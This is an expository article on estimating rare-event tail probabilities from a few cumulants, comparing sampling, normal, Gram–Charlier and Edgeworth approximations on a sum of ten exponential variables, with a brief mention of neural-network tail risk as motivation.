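# Estimating Rare-Event Probabilities from a Few Cumulants

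## Cumulants, tails and why sampling fails for rare events

A tail probability is the probability that a random quantity X exceeds a given threshold x, such as the probability that a portfolio loses more than its reserves in a day or that a river rises above its levee. People who want such a probability often don't know the full distribution of X. They have only a short list of summary numbers, typically the mean, the variance, the skewness (a measure of lopsidedness), the kurtosis (a measure of how much extreme values contribute) and perhaps a few more. In a suitable form, these are the distribution's first few *cumulants*. Several methods, some more than a century old, use them to estimate P(X > x).

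The cumulants can be estimated from data or computed algebraically. Algebra is attractive when events are too rare to sample reliably, such as a neural network's rarest outputs. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that even billions of samples might not contain one bad case. The *tracked* cumulants are those that someone has computed or estimated, and the rest are unknown.

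### An example with an exact answer

The sum S of ten independent exponential variables, each with mean 1, is a useful test case because the right answer is known. An exponential variable is the usual model for the wait until an event that is equally likely to happen at any moment, so S is the wait for the tenth event when events arrive at random, one per minute on average.

The wait exceeds x minutes exactly when nine or fewer events have arrived by minute x. The number of arrivals by then has a Poisson distribution with mean x, so

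$$P(S>x)=e^{-x}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\frac{x^k}{k!}.$$

At x = 20, the sum is about 2.42 million and $e^{-20}$ is about $2.06\times10^{-9}$, so P(S > 20) = $4.995\times10^{-3}$, or one run in 200. The same calculation gives P(S > 30) = $7.12\times10^{-6}$ (one in 140,000) and P(S > 40) = $3.93\times10^{-9}$ (one in 255 million). S has mean 10 and variance 10, so these thresholds are 3.16, 6.32 and 9.49 standard deviations above the mean.

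### How little a sample says about rare events

The obvious way to estimate a probability p is to draw N independent samples and take the fraction that land beyond the threshold. This estimate is right on average. Its standard deviation, as a fraction of p, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}},$$

a formula that *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives for engineering systems under random loads. The quantity that matters is Np, the expected number of hits. For an error of about 10% one needs roughly 100 hits, so N has to be about 100/p. In the example that means 20,000 samples for the threshold 20, 14 million for 30 and 25 billion for 40.

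For probabilities below 1/N, sampling has a worse problem than noise. Suppose we simulate S a million times to estimate the probability that it exceeds 40. There is a 99.6% chance that no run exceeds 40 and the estimate is zero. Otherwise the estimate is at least one in a million, which is at least 255 times too high, so no possible estimate is close to the true probability.

A sample without hits does give an upper bound on the event's probability p. If p were 3/N, the chance of seeing no hit in N draws would be about 5%, so a sample with no hits lets us say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/N. A million draws without a hit are good evidence against a p of one in a hundred thousand, but they can hardly distinguish one in a hundred million from one in a trillion.

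Whether this matters depends on the kind of error. The *absolute* error of an estimate is its distance from p, and the *relative* error is that distance divided by p. An estimate of zero for P(S > 40) has an absolute error of less than four billionths. But a process that runs a billion times will pass the threshold about four times, while an estimate of zero predicts that it never will. The rare-event literature therefore judges estimates by relative error. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) counts an estimate as a failure when it misses p by more than a chosen fraction of p, so an estimate of zero always fails.

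(Relative error has one awkward feature. An estimate that is too low can never be off by more than 100%, so one that is a hundred times too low and one that is a billion times too low look nearly the same. For low estimates the ratio of the true value to the estimate is more informative.)

Variance-reduction methods improve on plain sampling by simulating from an altered distribution in which the rare event is common, then reweighting the results. According to *Safe Start* (2026), the required sample size in favourable settings then grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, whereas with plain sampling it grows like 1/p. These methods require a simulator and a good choice of altered distribution. Someone who has only a few cumulants has neither, and must estimate the tail probability from the cumulants.

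### Moments and cumulants

The r-th *moment* of X is the average of its r-th power, $\mu'_r=E[X^r]$. The r-th *central* moment $\mu_r$ is the same thing measured from the mean, $E[(X-\mu'_1)^r]$. The moment generating function packs all the moments into one function of an auxiliary variable t:

$$M(t)=E[e^{tX}]=1+\mu'_1t+\mu'_2\frac{t^2}{2!}+\mu'_3\frac{t^3}{3!}+\cdots$$

Its logarithm is the *cumulant generating function* (CGF), and the cumulants $\kappa_r$ are the coefficients of the logarithm when one expands it in the same form:

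$$K(t)=\log M(t)=\kappa_1t+\kappa_2\frac{t^2}{2!}+\kappa_3\frac{t^3}{3!}+\cdots$$

To get cumulants from moments, call everything after the 1 in M(t) y, use $\log(1+y)=y-y^2/2+y^3/3-\cdots$, and collect powers of t. The power $t^2$, for instance, turns up in y with coefficient $\mu'_2/2$ and in $-y^2/2$ with coefficient $-\mu_1'^2/2$, so $\kappa_2=\mu'_2-\mu_1'^2$, which is the variance. Lecture notes from Simon Fraser University carry the calculation through to the fourth order:

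$$\begin{aligned}
\kappa_1&=\mu'_1\\
\kappa_2&=\mu'_2-\mu_1'^2=\mu_2\\
\kappa_3&=\mu'_3-3\mu'_1\mu'_2+2\mu_1'^3=\mu_3\\
\kappa_4&=\mu'_4-4\mu'_1\mu'_3-3\mu_2'^2+12\mu_1'^2\mu'_2-6\mu_1'^4=\mu_4-3\mu_2^2
\end{aligned}$$

So the second and third cumulants are simply central moments. From the fourth on they are something new.

An exponential variable with mean 1 is a good check on the formulas. Its first four moments are 1, 2, 6 and 24, which give cumulants 1, 1, 2 and 6. The generating function gives the whole sequence at once. Since M(t) = 1/(1 − t) for t < 1, we have $K(t)=-\log(1-t)=t+t^2/2+t^3/3+\cdots$, and matching coefficients gives $\kappa_r=(r-1)!$.

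The CGF of a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² is $\mu t+\sigma^2t^2/2$, so all its cumulants from the third on are zero. No other distribution has this property, which makes the higher cumulants a natural measure of departure from normality.

M(t) can be infinite for every positive t even when all the moments are finite. The CGF is then no use as a function, although the cumulants still exist. *The Method of Cumulants for the Normal Approximation* (Döring, Jansen and Schubert, 2021) therefore defines cumulants from $E[e^{itX}]$, where i is the imaginary unit. This average is always finite, and the two definitions agree where both work.

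### Adding and rescaling

Cumulants are useful because they add for independent variables. If X and Y are independent, the average of $e^{t(X+Y)}$ is the product of the averages of $e^{tX}$ and $e^{tY}$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the CGF of X + Y is the sum of the two CGFs, and each cumulant of X + Y is the sum of the corresponding cumulants of X and Y.

Central moments do this only up to the third order. For the fourth, MathWorld's *Cumulant* gives the rule

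$$\mu_4(X+Y)=\mu_4(X)+6\mu_2(X)\mu_2(Y)+\mu_4(Y),$$

with a mixed term in the middle. An exponential variable has fourth central moment 9, and the sum of ten has 360, not 90. The fourth cumulant goes from 6 to 60, as it should. In general S has $\kappa_r=10\,(r-1)!$, so its first five cumulants are 10, 10, 20, 60 and 240.

Cumulants also behave simply when the units change. Adding a constant to X shifts the mean and leaves every other cumulant alone, and multiplying X by c multiplies $\kappa_r$ by $c^r$. (The Danish statistician Thiele introduced them, and the older name "semi-invariants" refers to this behaviour. "Cumulants", Döring and colleagues report, was a proposal of Fisher and Wishart.) To compare shapes, one subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The result has mean 0 and variance 1, and its remaining cumulants are the standardised ones,

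$$\lambda_r=\frac{\kappa_r}{\kappa_2^{r/2}}.$$

Here λ3 is the skewness and λ4 is the excess kurtosis, called "excess" because subtracting $3\mu_2^2$ makes it zero for a normal distribution. For S, the skewness is $20/10^{3/2}=0.632$ and the excess kurtosis is $60/10^2=0.6$.

Now take a sum of n independent terms with the same distribution. Its r-th cumulant is n times that of one term, and its standard deviation is √n times as large, so

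$$\lambda_r(\text{sum})=\frac{n\kappa_r}{(n\kappa_2)^{r/2}}=n^{1-r/2}\,\lambda_r(\text{one term}).$$

Skewness falls like 1/√n, excess kurtosis like 1/n, and the next standardized cumulant like $n^{-3/2}$. As n grows, all the standardized cumulants beyond the variance approach zero, which is the central limit theorem in terms of cumulants. The pattern also extends beyond plain sums. *Improved Inference for the Signal Significance* (2016) assumes the same rates, which it calls typical, for a statistic that measures how strongly data support the presence of a signal.

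High-order cumulants need not be small at fixed n, because the rate $n^{1-r/2}$ only describes how the cumulant of one fixed order r changes as n increases. For S the standardised cumulants are $(r-1)!/10^{r/2-1}$ (Döring and colleagues work out this family as an example). From the third to the eighth they are 0.632, 0.6, 0.76, 1.2, 2.3 and 5.0, and the factorial keeps them growing from there. The CGF divides each by r!, which limits their effect for small t. Still, small values of λ3 and λ4 are not enough to justify ignoring the untracked cumulants.

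### The normal approximation

Someone who tracks only the mean and variance can pretend that S is normal. For the three thresholds, and for the mean itself, this gives:

| Threshold | Standard deviations above the mean | Exact probability | Normal approximation | Exact ÷ normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.458 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 3.16 | 4.995 × 10⁻³ | 7.83 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 |
| 30 | 6.32 | 7.12 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 56,000 |
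| 40 | 9.49 | 3.93 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.19 × 10⁻²¹ | 3.3 trillion |

The absolute error shrinks down the table, from 0.042 at the mean to 0.004 at 20 and then to almost nothing, even as the estimate becomes useless. The standard guarantee for the normal approximation does not help, because it concerns absolute error. Results of the Berry–Esseen type, one of which Döring and colleagues prove, bound the largest gap between the true and the normal probability over all thresholds. For a sum of n such terms, the bound is a constant times 1/√n. An estimate can satisfy this bound and still be wrong by a factor of a trillion when the true probability is a few billionths.

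The normal approximation fails because its tail falls like $e^{-(x-10)^2/20}$, with a square in the exponent, while the exact tail of S falls roughly like $e^{-x}$ times a power of x. Between x = 30 and x = 40, the true probability drops by a factor of about 1,800 and the normal one by a factor of about 100 billion. Adding more terms to the sum moves the failure further into the tail but doesn't remove it. Durisi and Lancho's *Notes on the saddlepoint expansion* plots the tail of a sum of 100 gamma variables, which has the same distribution as a sum of 400 exponentials, and even there the normal approximation is accurate only for thresholds close to the mean.

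### Hermite polynomials

Skewness and kurtosis contain information that the normal approximation throws away. The classical way to put it back is to multiply the normal density by a correction made of Hermite polynomials. Write φ(x) for the standard normal density, $e^{-x^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Differentiating φ repeatedly always gives φ times a polynomial, and that polynomial, up to sign, is $He_k$:

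$$\frac{d^k}{dx^k}\varphi(x)=(-1)^kHe_k(x)\,\varphi(x).$$

The ones that matter most for what follows are

$$\begin{aligned}
He_2(x)&=x^2-1\\
He_3(x)&=x^3-3x\\
He_4(x)&=x^4-6x^2+3\\
He_5(x)&=x^5-10x^3+15x
\end{aligned}$$

and the rule $He_{k+1}(x)=x\,He_k(x)-k\,He_{k-1}(x)$ produces the rest, starting from $He_0=1$ and $He_1=x$. Physicists use a differently scaled family that goes by the same name, and Nica and Ortmann (2025), in *A Gaussian integral formula for the Hermite polynomials*, devote a section to warning readers not to mix them up.

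The polynomials are *orthogonal* under the normal density, which means the integral of $He_j(x)He_k(x)\varphi(x)$ over the whole line is zero when j and k differ. The integral is k! when they are equal. Orthogonality lets us fit each polynomial's coefficient separately.

Hermite polynomials are also directly linked to cumulants. If X has mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $He_3(X)$ is $E[X^3]$, since the linear term averages to zero, and that is λ3. The average of $He_4(X)$ is $E[X^4]-6+3=E[X^4]-3$, which is λ4. The average of $He_5(X)$ is $E[X^5]-10E[X^3]$, which is λ5. The pattern stops at the sixth order, where the average of $He_6(X)$ is $\lambda_6+10\lambda_3^2$. Later expansions differ partly in how they treat the extra $\lambda_3^2$ term.

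For tail probabilities the useful fact is that integration lowers the degree by one:

$$\int_x^\infty He_k(u)\varphi(u)\,du=He_{k-1}(x)\,\varphi(x)\qquad(k\ge1).$$

A density correction with $He_3$, $He_4$ and $He_6$ therefore becomes a tail-probability correction with $He_2$, $He_3$ and $He_5$. *Edgeworth Expansions for Linear Rank Statistics Using Stein's Method* (Schneller, 2025) applies the second-order expansion, which contains the last three polynomials, to a family of test statistics.

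These Hermite polynomials grow quickly away from the centre. At 3.16 standard deviations, which corresponds to the threshold of 20 in the example, $He_2$, $He_3$ and $He_5$ are 9, 22 and 47. At 6.32 they are 39, 234 and 7,684, so the $He_5$ term can dominate the answer even when its coefficient is small.

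## The Gram–Charlier series and its negative densities

The Gram–Charlier series, named after Jørgen Pedersen Gram and Carl Charlier, multiplies the normal density by a sum of Hermite polynomials whose coefficients come directly from the cumulants. It is easy to derive and very accurate near the centre of a distribution. However, it can give negative probabilities, and for many distributions, including the ten-exponential example, adding cumulants eventually makes it less accurate.

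### From moments to a tail formula

Let Z be the variable after standardising, with density f. Suppose that f is the normal density times a series,

$$f(z)=\varphi(z)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}c_k\,He_k(z).$$

To find one coefficient, multiply both sides by $He_j(z)$ and integrate. The left side becomes the average of $He_j(Z)$. On the right, orthogonality removes every term except k = j, which leaves $c_j\,j!$. So

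$$c_j=\frac{E[He_j(Z)]}{j!}.$$

Since $He_j$ is a polynomial, this average is a combination of moments, and the averages from the previous section give

$$c_0=1,\quad c_1=c_2=0,\quad c_3=\frac{\lambda_3}{6},\quad c_4=\frac{\lambda_4}{24},\quad c_5=\frac{\lambda_5}{120},\quad c_6=\frac{\lambda_6+10\lambda_3^2}{720}.$$

With four tracked cumulants the simplest course is to stop at k = 4. The density is then

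$$g(z)=\varphi(z)\left[1+\frac{\lambda_3}{6}He_3(z)+\frac{\lambda_4}{24}He_4(z)\right],$$

and integrating from z upwards lowers each polynomial by one degree:

$$P(Z>z)\approx Q(z)+\varphi(z)\left[\frac{\lambda_3}{6}He_2(z)+\frac{\lambda_4}{24}He_3(z)\right],$$

where Q(z) is the normal tail probability.

Stopping here sets $c_6=0$, which forces the truncated density's sixth cumulant to be $-10\lambda_3^2$, whereas setting the untracked cumulants to zero would make it 0. (No distribution has cumulants that stop at the fourth, by Marcinkiewicz's theorem, discussed later.) For S, $-10\lambda_3^2$ is −4, while the true sixth cumulant is 1.2. The Edgeworth expansion instead keeps the known part of $c_6$, $\lambda_3^2/72$, because it groups terms by powers of n.

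The series suits problems in which cumulants are easier to get than samples. Privault and Thieullen (2022), in *Closed-form modeling of neuronal spike train statistics using multivariate Hawkes cumulants*, use a recursion to compute the exact cumulants of the voltages in a small model network of neurons, then use the series to approximate the voltage densities. Ten million simulated runs were not enough to estimate the fourth joint cumulant of four neurons, though the exact calculation was also slow, taking about four hours on a laptop. Auconi, Codello and colleagues (2025), in *Field Theory of Bayesian Rate Estimation*, use moments from a perturbation calculation in the series and compare the result with simulations, in a regime where the distribution is close to normal.

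### The ten-exponential example

For S we have λ3 = 0.632 and λ4 = 0.6, so the two coefficients are 0.1054 and 0.025. At the threshold 20, z is 3.162, $He_2$ is 9 and $He_3$ is 22.1. The square bracket in the tail formula is 0.949 + 0.553 = 1.502. Multiplying by φ(z) = 0.002688 and adding the normal tail of 0.000783 gives 4.82 × 10⁻³, only 3.5% below the exact value. The other thresholds work the same way:

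| Threshold | Exact probability | Gram–Charlier, four cumulants | Exact ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45793 | 0.45795 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 4.995 × 10⁻³ | 4.82 × 10⁻³ | 1.04 |
| 30 | 7.12 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 860 |
| 40 | 3.93 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 11 billion |

At 10 and 20 this is a huge improvement on the normal approximation. At 30 the correction raises the normal tail by a factor of 65, but a factor of 56,000 was needed, so the estimate is still too small by a factor of about 860. It falls short because a polynomial multiplied by $e^{-z^2/2}$ still falls off like $e^{-z^2/2}$, whatever its coefficients are.

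### Where the density is negative

The polynomial in g(z) can drop below zero. For S this happens between about 2.8 and 4.4 standard deviations below the mean, which corresponds to values of S between 1.1 and −4.0. (S can't be negative at all, but the series has no information about that.)

The true probability that S is below 1 is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, but the four-cumulant formula gives −0.0005, which puts the probability that S exceeds 1 at 1.0005. Where the estimated density is negative, raising the threshold raises the estimated probability of exceeding it, which is impossible for a real distribution. The estimated density always integrates to exactly 1, because every polynomial from $He_1$ on integrates to zero against φ, so a negative stretch also means too much probability elsewhere.

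In this example the density is negative in the lower tail. For a quantity with the opposite skewness, such as −S, it would be negative in the upper tail, which is the part used to estimate the risk of large values. In finance, León, Mencia and Sentana (2007) point out in *Parametric properties of semi-nonparametric distributions, with applications to option valuation* that options can be combined into a contract that pays out only if the asset ends up where the density is negative. The model gives this contract a negative price, although its holder can never lose money by owning it.

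Negative values also occur in practice. In *Effect of third- and fourth-order moments on the modeling of Unresolved Transition*, Pain, Gilleron and colleagues (2018) used the four-moment series to model the distribution of spectral lines in highly ionised atoms. The series went negative for a vanadium ion, and they left it out of the plot for a cobalt ion because it had such large unphysical bumps.

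A positive density can still give a poor estimate. The truncated density is positive everywhere in the upper tail of S, but at 30 the estimate is 860 times too low.

### Which skewness and kurtosis are safe

For which pairs (λ3, λ4) is g nowhere negative? Barton and Dennis worked out the answer numerically in 1952, and Jondeau and Rockinger (1999), in *Estimating Gram-Charlier Expansions with Positivity Constraints*, give a clear account of the geometry. Fix a value of z. The condition

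$$1+\frac{\lambda_3}{6}He_3(z)+\frac{\lambda_4}{24}He_4(z)\ge0$$

then rules out everything on one side of a straight line in the plane of skewness and kurtosis. Each z gives another line, and the safe region is what remains after all of them. Its boundary is the curve that the lines trace out, which one finds by requiring the expression and its derivative in z to be zero together:

$$\lambda_3=-\frac{24\,He_3(z)}{d(z)},\qquad \lambda_4=\frac{72\,He_2(z)}{d(z)},\qquad d(z)=z^6-3z^4+9z^2+9,$$

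for $|z|\ge\sqrt3$. The region is a small oval. Excess kurtosis has to lie between 0 and 4, and the skewness can never exceed 1.049 in size, a value it reaches only when the excess kurtosis is about 2.45. If the excess kurtosis is zero, the skewness must be zero as well, since otherwise the cubic term takes over far out on one side and drags the density below zero.

At S's excess kurtosis of 0.6, the largest skewness inside the region is 0.553, so S, with a skewness of 0.632, falls outside. No sum of exponentials falls inside, however many terms it has. The sum of n exponentials has skewness 2/√n and excess kurtosis 6/n, so its excess kurtosis is 1.5 times the square of its skewness, and that curve stays outside the region until it reaches the origin. Adding terms only moves the stretch where the density is negative further from the mean. With 100 exponentials, it starts 3.6 standard deviations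 below the mean.

A usable closed form took much longer to arrive. Kwon published one in 2019 and 2022, with nested radicals and arc cosines. Kim, Lee and Choi (2026), in *A Separation Method for Quartic Positivity and the Valid Region of Gram-Charlier*, reduced it to three inequalities. With $c_3=\lambda_3/6$, $c_4=\lambda_4/24$ and $A=3c_3^2+24c_4^2+4c_4$, the density is positive everywhere when

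$$\begin{aligned}
&0<c_4<\tfrac16,\\
&3c_3^2+48c_4^2<\sqrt{48}\;c_4\sqrt{A},\\
&(1+6c_4)\,c_3^2+16c_4^2(1+2c_4)<\sqrt{4/27}\;A^{3/2}.
\end{aligned}$$

(The last inequality here has an exponent of −1/2 on the factor 27/4. The paper's final display has −3/2, but the display before it has −1/2, which agrees with the numerical boundary.) S passes the first two tests and narrowly fails the third, with 0.0233 on the left side and 0.0220 on the right.

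Tracking more cumulants raises the degree of the polynomial and the number of dimensions of the region. *The valid regions of Gram–Charlier densities with high-order cumulants* handles this case numerically with semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation that can constrain a polynomial to be positive.

### Why more cumulants don't rescue the series

Since all the cumulants of S are known, we can simply keep adding terms. This table shows the estimate divided by the exact probability, so a perfect method would give 1:

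| Highest cumulant used | Threshold 20 | Threshold 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 0.16 | 0.00002 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 1.30 | 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 2.04 | 1.04 |
| 14 | −0.23 | 2.7 |

At 20, the estimate is most accurate with four cumulants. Adding more makes it swing more and more widely, and with fourteen it is negative. The 3.5% error was therefore partly luck. At 30, many of the extra terms improve the estimate, and with twelve cumulants it is nearly right, but only because it is rising past the true value as terms are added.

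The cause is the tail of the distribution. *Rényi Divergences in Central Limit Theorems* relates the size of the coefficients to the density, and in the present notation *Rényi Divergences in Central Limit Theorems* (2025) has

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}k!\,c_k^2=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{f(z)^2}{\varphi(z)}\,dz.$$

Dividing by φ means multiplying by $e^{z^2/2}$, so the integral is finite only if $f(z)^2$ shrinks faster than that factor grows. Roughly, f must fall off faster than $e^{-z^2/4}$. Harald Cramér's classical convergence condition for the series has the same threshold. *Rényi divergence and the central limit theorem* (2016) describes Cramér's example $e^{-\lambda x^2}$, whose series at x = 0 converges when λ ≥ 1/4 and diverges when λ < 1/4.

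A normal density with variance 2 is exactly at this threshold, so the condition excludes even some mixtures of normal distributions. For example, if Z is usually close to zero but one time in ten comes from a normal distribution with variance 3, the sum of squares is infinite. Exponential tails are far heavier. After standardising, the density of S falls roughly like $e^{-\sqrt{10}\,z}$, so the integrand eventually grows like $e^{z^2/2-2\sqrt{10}\,z}$ and the integral is infinite. Summing n exponentials replaces √10 by √n, so with a larger n the growth starts at a larger z, but the integral is still infinite.

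Blinnikov and Moessner (1997), in *Expansions for nearly Gaussian distributions*, show the Gram–Charlier series diverging for chi-squared distributions. 2S also has a chi-squared distribution, with 20 degrees of freedom. In their plots for 5 degrees of freedom, the approximation gets rapidly worse as the number of terms rises from 2 to 6, 12 and 36. They call the Gram–Charlier series the most suspect of the expansions they compare.

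A divergent series can still be useful to a method that uses only four cumulants, because its first few terms can be very accurate if the size of the remaining error is roughly known. But truncating the Gram–Charlier series at a given polynomial doesn't control that error, because terms of very different degree can have similar size. For S, for example, $c_6$ is larger than $c_5$.

### Keeping the density positive

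The most direct repair is to restrict skewness and kurtosis to values inside the oval. Jondeau and Rockinger do this by writing the two as functions of two unrestricted numbers, chosen so that the result is always inside the oval, and an ordinary optimiser then searches over those numbers. They tested this on options on the French franc against the German mark from 25 April 1997, a few days after President Chirac called snap elections. The unrestricted fit fell outside the oval and gave a density that was negative in places, while the restricted fit gave a proper density with substantially different skewness and kurtosis.

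That is reasonable when the two parameters are being fitted to prices, but less attractive when they are known. Cutting the skewness of S from 0.632 to 0.553 while keeping its kurtosis would bring it inside the region. The density would then be nonnegative, but its third cumulant would be wrong, and the estimate at 20 would be 10% low instead of 3.5% low.

Gallant and Nychka's alternative, from 1987, is to square the polynomial:

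$$f(x)=\frac{\varphi(x)}{N}\left(\sum_{i=0}^{m}a_i\,He_i(x)\right)^2,$$

where N makes the total probability 1. No restriction on the $a_i$ is necessary. León and colleagues show that with m = 2, plus a free location and scale, this family covers a much wider range of skewness and kurtosis than the safe Gram–Charlier densities do with the same number of parameters. It even includes negative excess kurtosis.

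The drawback is that the parameters are no longer the skewness and kurtosis. Multiplying out the square gives a Gram–Charlier series of degree 2m whose coefficients are quadratic in the $a_i$. The cumulants are easy to compute from the parameters, but recovering the parameters from the cumulants requires solving a system of nonlinear equations.

For S, those equations have a solution with m = 2, namely $a_0=1$, $a_1=-0.369$ and $a_2=0.222$, which reproduces all four cumulants after shifting and rescaling. The resulting density is positive everywhere, but its tail estimates are worse. It gives 4.1 × 10⁻³ at 20, 18% too low, and 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ at 30, too low by a factor of about 46,000. The squared polynomial spreads the probability out, so the normal density it multiplies must be narrower to keep the variance right, with a standard deviation 0.81 times that of S. This narrower normal density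 makes the far tail fall off too quickly.

Most applications do not solve for the cumulants. Liao, Oguri and Carpenter (2026), in *Non-Gaussian Uncertainty Estimation via Semi-nonparametric Density*, fit the coefficients to simulated samples by maximum likelihood to estimate densities for the uncertain state of a chaotic system. The fitting problem is convex only once the sign of the polynomial is fixed at every sample, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sign patterns for 1,000 samples. They use the pattern with all signs positive, which did well in their tests on single-peaked distributions. A method that starts from samples is also of little use when the reason for using cumulants is that the event is too rare to sample.

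One can also improve the convergence and accept that the density may be negative in places. The Gauss–Hermite series does this with polynomials that are orthogonal under $e^{-x^2}$, and Blinnikov and Moessner find that it behaves much better on the chi-squared examples. But its coefficients are averages of a polynomial times φ, so they depend on the whole density rather than on finitely many moments. Blinnikov and Moessner consider this a serious loss for theoretical work, where one often has only the moments.

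The remaining option is to replace the polynomial correction with a family of true distributions that has four adjustable parameters. Pain and colleagues recommend the normal inverse Gaussian for asymmetric spectra. It is never negative, its parameters follow directly from the first four moments, and its tails are heavier than those of a normal distribution. However, its excess kurtosis must exceed 5/3 of its squared skewness. For S, the ten-exponential example, the ratio is 3/2, so this family cannot match its first four moments either. When a four-parameter family does fit, the far tail depends on which family is chosen. Pain and colleagues gave two families the same first four moments and got slightly different spectra, which they attribute to the higher moments.

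## The Edgeworth expansion and its error in the far tail

The Edgeworth expansion uses the same Hermite polynomials as the Gram–Charlier series but groups them differently. For a sum of n independent random variables, it first adds all the terms that shrink like 1/√n, then all those that shrink like 1/n, and so on. Francis Edgeworth introduced the series in 1905. Harald Cramér later showed that, under fairly general conditions, its error is of the same order as the first term left out (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Edgeworth series*). The Gram–Charlier series has no such guarantee. Cramér's result concerns absolute error, so it is little help with rare events.

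### Grouping terms by size

Katholi (2015), in *The Derivation of the Edgeworth Expansion*, works through the algebra in full. The CGF of the standardised sum is

$$K(t)=\frac{t^2}{2}+\frac{\lambda_3t^3}{6}+\frac{\lambda_4t^4}{24}+\frac{\lambda_5t^5}{120}+\cdots$$

The first term alone would give a normal distribution. To get the moment generating function, exponentiate K(t), keep $e^{t^2/2}$ as a factor, and expand the rest with $e^y=1+y+y^2/2+\cdots$:

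$$M(t)=e^{t^2/2}\left[1+\frac{\lambda_3t^3}{6}+\left(\frac{\lambda_4t^4}{24}+\frac{\lambda_3^2t^6}{72}\right)+\left(\frac{\lambda_5t^5}{120}+\frac{\lambda_3\lambda_4t^7}{144}+\frac{\lambda_3^3t^9}{1296}\right)+\cdots\right]$$

The round brackets group terms that shrink at the same rate as n grows. Skewness shrinks like 1/√n, so its square shrinks like 1/n, as kurtosis does. The squared-skewness term, which comes from $y^2/2$, therefore belongs with the kurtosis term even though its polynomial has a higher degree.

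Since $t^ke^{t^2/2}$ is the integral of $e^{tz}He_k(z)\varphi(z)$ over all z, each $t^k$ in M(t) becomes a $He_k(z)$ in the density. Integrating from z upwards lowers each degree by one, which gives the tail formula with two corrections:

$$P(Z>z)\approx Q(z)+\varphi(z)\left[\frac{\lambda_3}{6}He_2(z)+\frac{\lambda_4}{24}He_3(z)+\frac{\lambda_3^2}{72}He_5(z)\right].$$

The four-cumulant Gram–Charlier formula is the same without the last term, which comes from the known part of $c_6$.

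Later corrections get long. The s-th has one term for every way of writing s as a sum of positive whole numbers, which means five terms in the fourth correction and 22 in the eighth. Valentin Petrov published a general formula in 1962, and Blinnikov and Moessner supply a simple algorithm for listing the terms. The s-th correction needs cumulants up to order s + 2, so four tracked cumulants are exactly enough for two full corrections. (Solving the expansion for the threshold instead of the probability gives the Cornish–Fisher formula, which has its own section.)

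### What the expansion needs

The first requirement is enough finite moments. The second is a smoothness condition, also due to Cramér, on the distribution of a single term X of the sum. *Assessing the Distribution Consistency of Sequential Data* (2009) states it as

$$\limsup_{|t|\to\infty}\left|E[e^{itX}]\right|<1.$$

The expansion approximates $E[e^{itX}]$ only near $t = 0$, but recovering a probability requires its value at every $t$. For a sum of $n$ independent copies of $X$, this expectation is raised to the $n$-th power. If its absolute value stays below some constant less than 1 when $t$ is away from 0, the contribution from those $t$, which the expansion ignores, shrinks exponentially with $n$. Any $X$ with a density meets this condition. For an exponential variable with mean 1, the absolute value is $1/\sqrt{1+t^2}$, which falls to zero as $|t|$ grows.

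Lattice variables, whose values are equally spaced, fail this condition. For them, the size of the average is periodic in t and keeps returning to 1. In practice, the problem is that the true distribution has jumps. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the probability of at least 60 heads is 0.0284 and the probability of more than 60 is 0.0176. A smooth approximation gives the same value for both, which is 0.0228 for the normal curve. These jumps shrink like 1/√n, as slowly as the skewness correction, so the error of a smooth expansion can't shrink faster than 1/√n at every threshold.

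The usual correction is to evaluate the curve halfway between lattice points and, at higher orders, to adjust the cumulants slightly. At 59.5 the normal curve gives 0.0287, within 1% of the probability of at least 60 heads. *A Uniform-in-P Edgeworth Expansion under Weak Cramér Conditions* (2018) cites Kolassa and McCullagh (1990) for a general result on lattice variables, and covers discrete variables that are not on a lattice. According to *A general partial Cramér's condition for Edgeworth expansion* (2025), Cramér's condition is still the most common assumption. The paper discusses a weaker version for problems where one component of a random vector is discrete.

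### The ten-exponential example

At the threshold 20, the normal tail is 0.00078. The skewness term adds 0.00255, the kurtosis term 0.00149 and the squared-skewness term 0.00071.

| Threshold | Exact probability | Skewness only | Both corrections | Exact ÷ both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45793 | 0.45795 | 0.45795 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 4.995 × 10⁻³ | 3.33 × 10⁻³ | 5.53 × 10⁻³ | 0.90 |
| 30 | 7.12 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 164 |
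| 40 | 3.93 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 840 million |

With both corrections, the estimate at 20 is 11% too high, which is worse than the 3.5% error of Gram–Charlier from the same four cumulants. Gram–Charlier is closer by coincidence. It leaves out the positive squared-skewness term, and at this threshold that offsets most of the error from leaving out the later corrections, which have a negative total.

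At 30, the Edgeworth estimate is about five times closer to the true probability than the Gram–Charlier estimate, but it is still too inaccurate to be useful. The squared-skewness term now makes up 81% of the Edgeworth estimate. The second correction should be smaller than the first, but it is twelve times as large.

### A guarantee about absolute error

If the terms have enough finite moments, the expansion with two corrections has an error of at most $C/n^{3/2}$ at every threshold, where the constant $C$ depends on the distribution of a single term. Mathematicians call such a bound *uniform*.

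For n = 10, $n^{-3/2}$ is about 0.03. If C were 1, an estimate of zero for every threshold from 20 upwards would satisfy the bound as well as the Edgeworth estimate does. With the same C, n would have to exceed 10,000 for the bound to fall below one in a million.

Relative error does vanish if z stays fixed while n grows, since the true probability then approaches Q(z), which is a fixed positive number. The problem arises when n is fixed and the threshold moves outwards. Kolassa and Li (2010), in *Multivariate saddlepoint approximations in tail probability and conditional inference*, describe the expansion as working well in the centre and deteriorating in the far tail. (How fast z can safely grow with n is the subject of a later section.)

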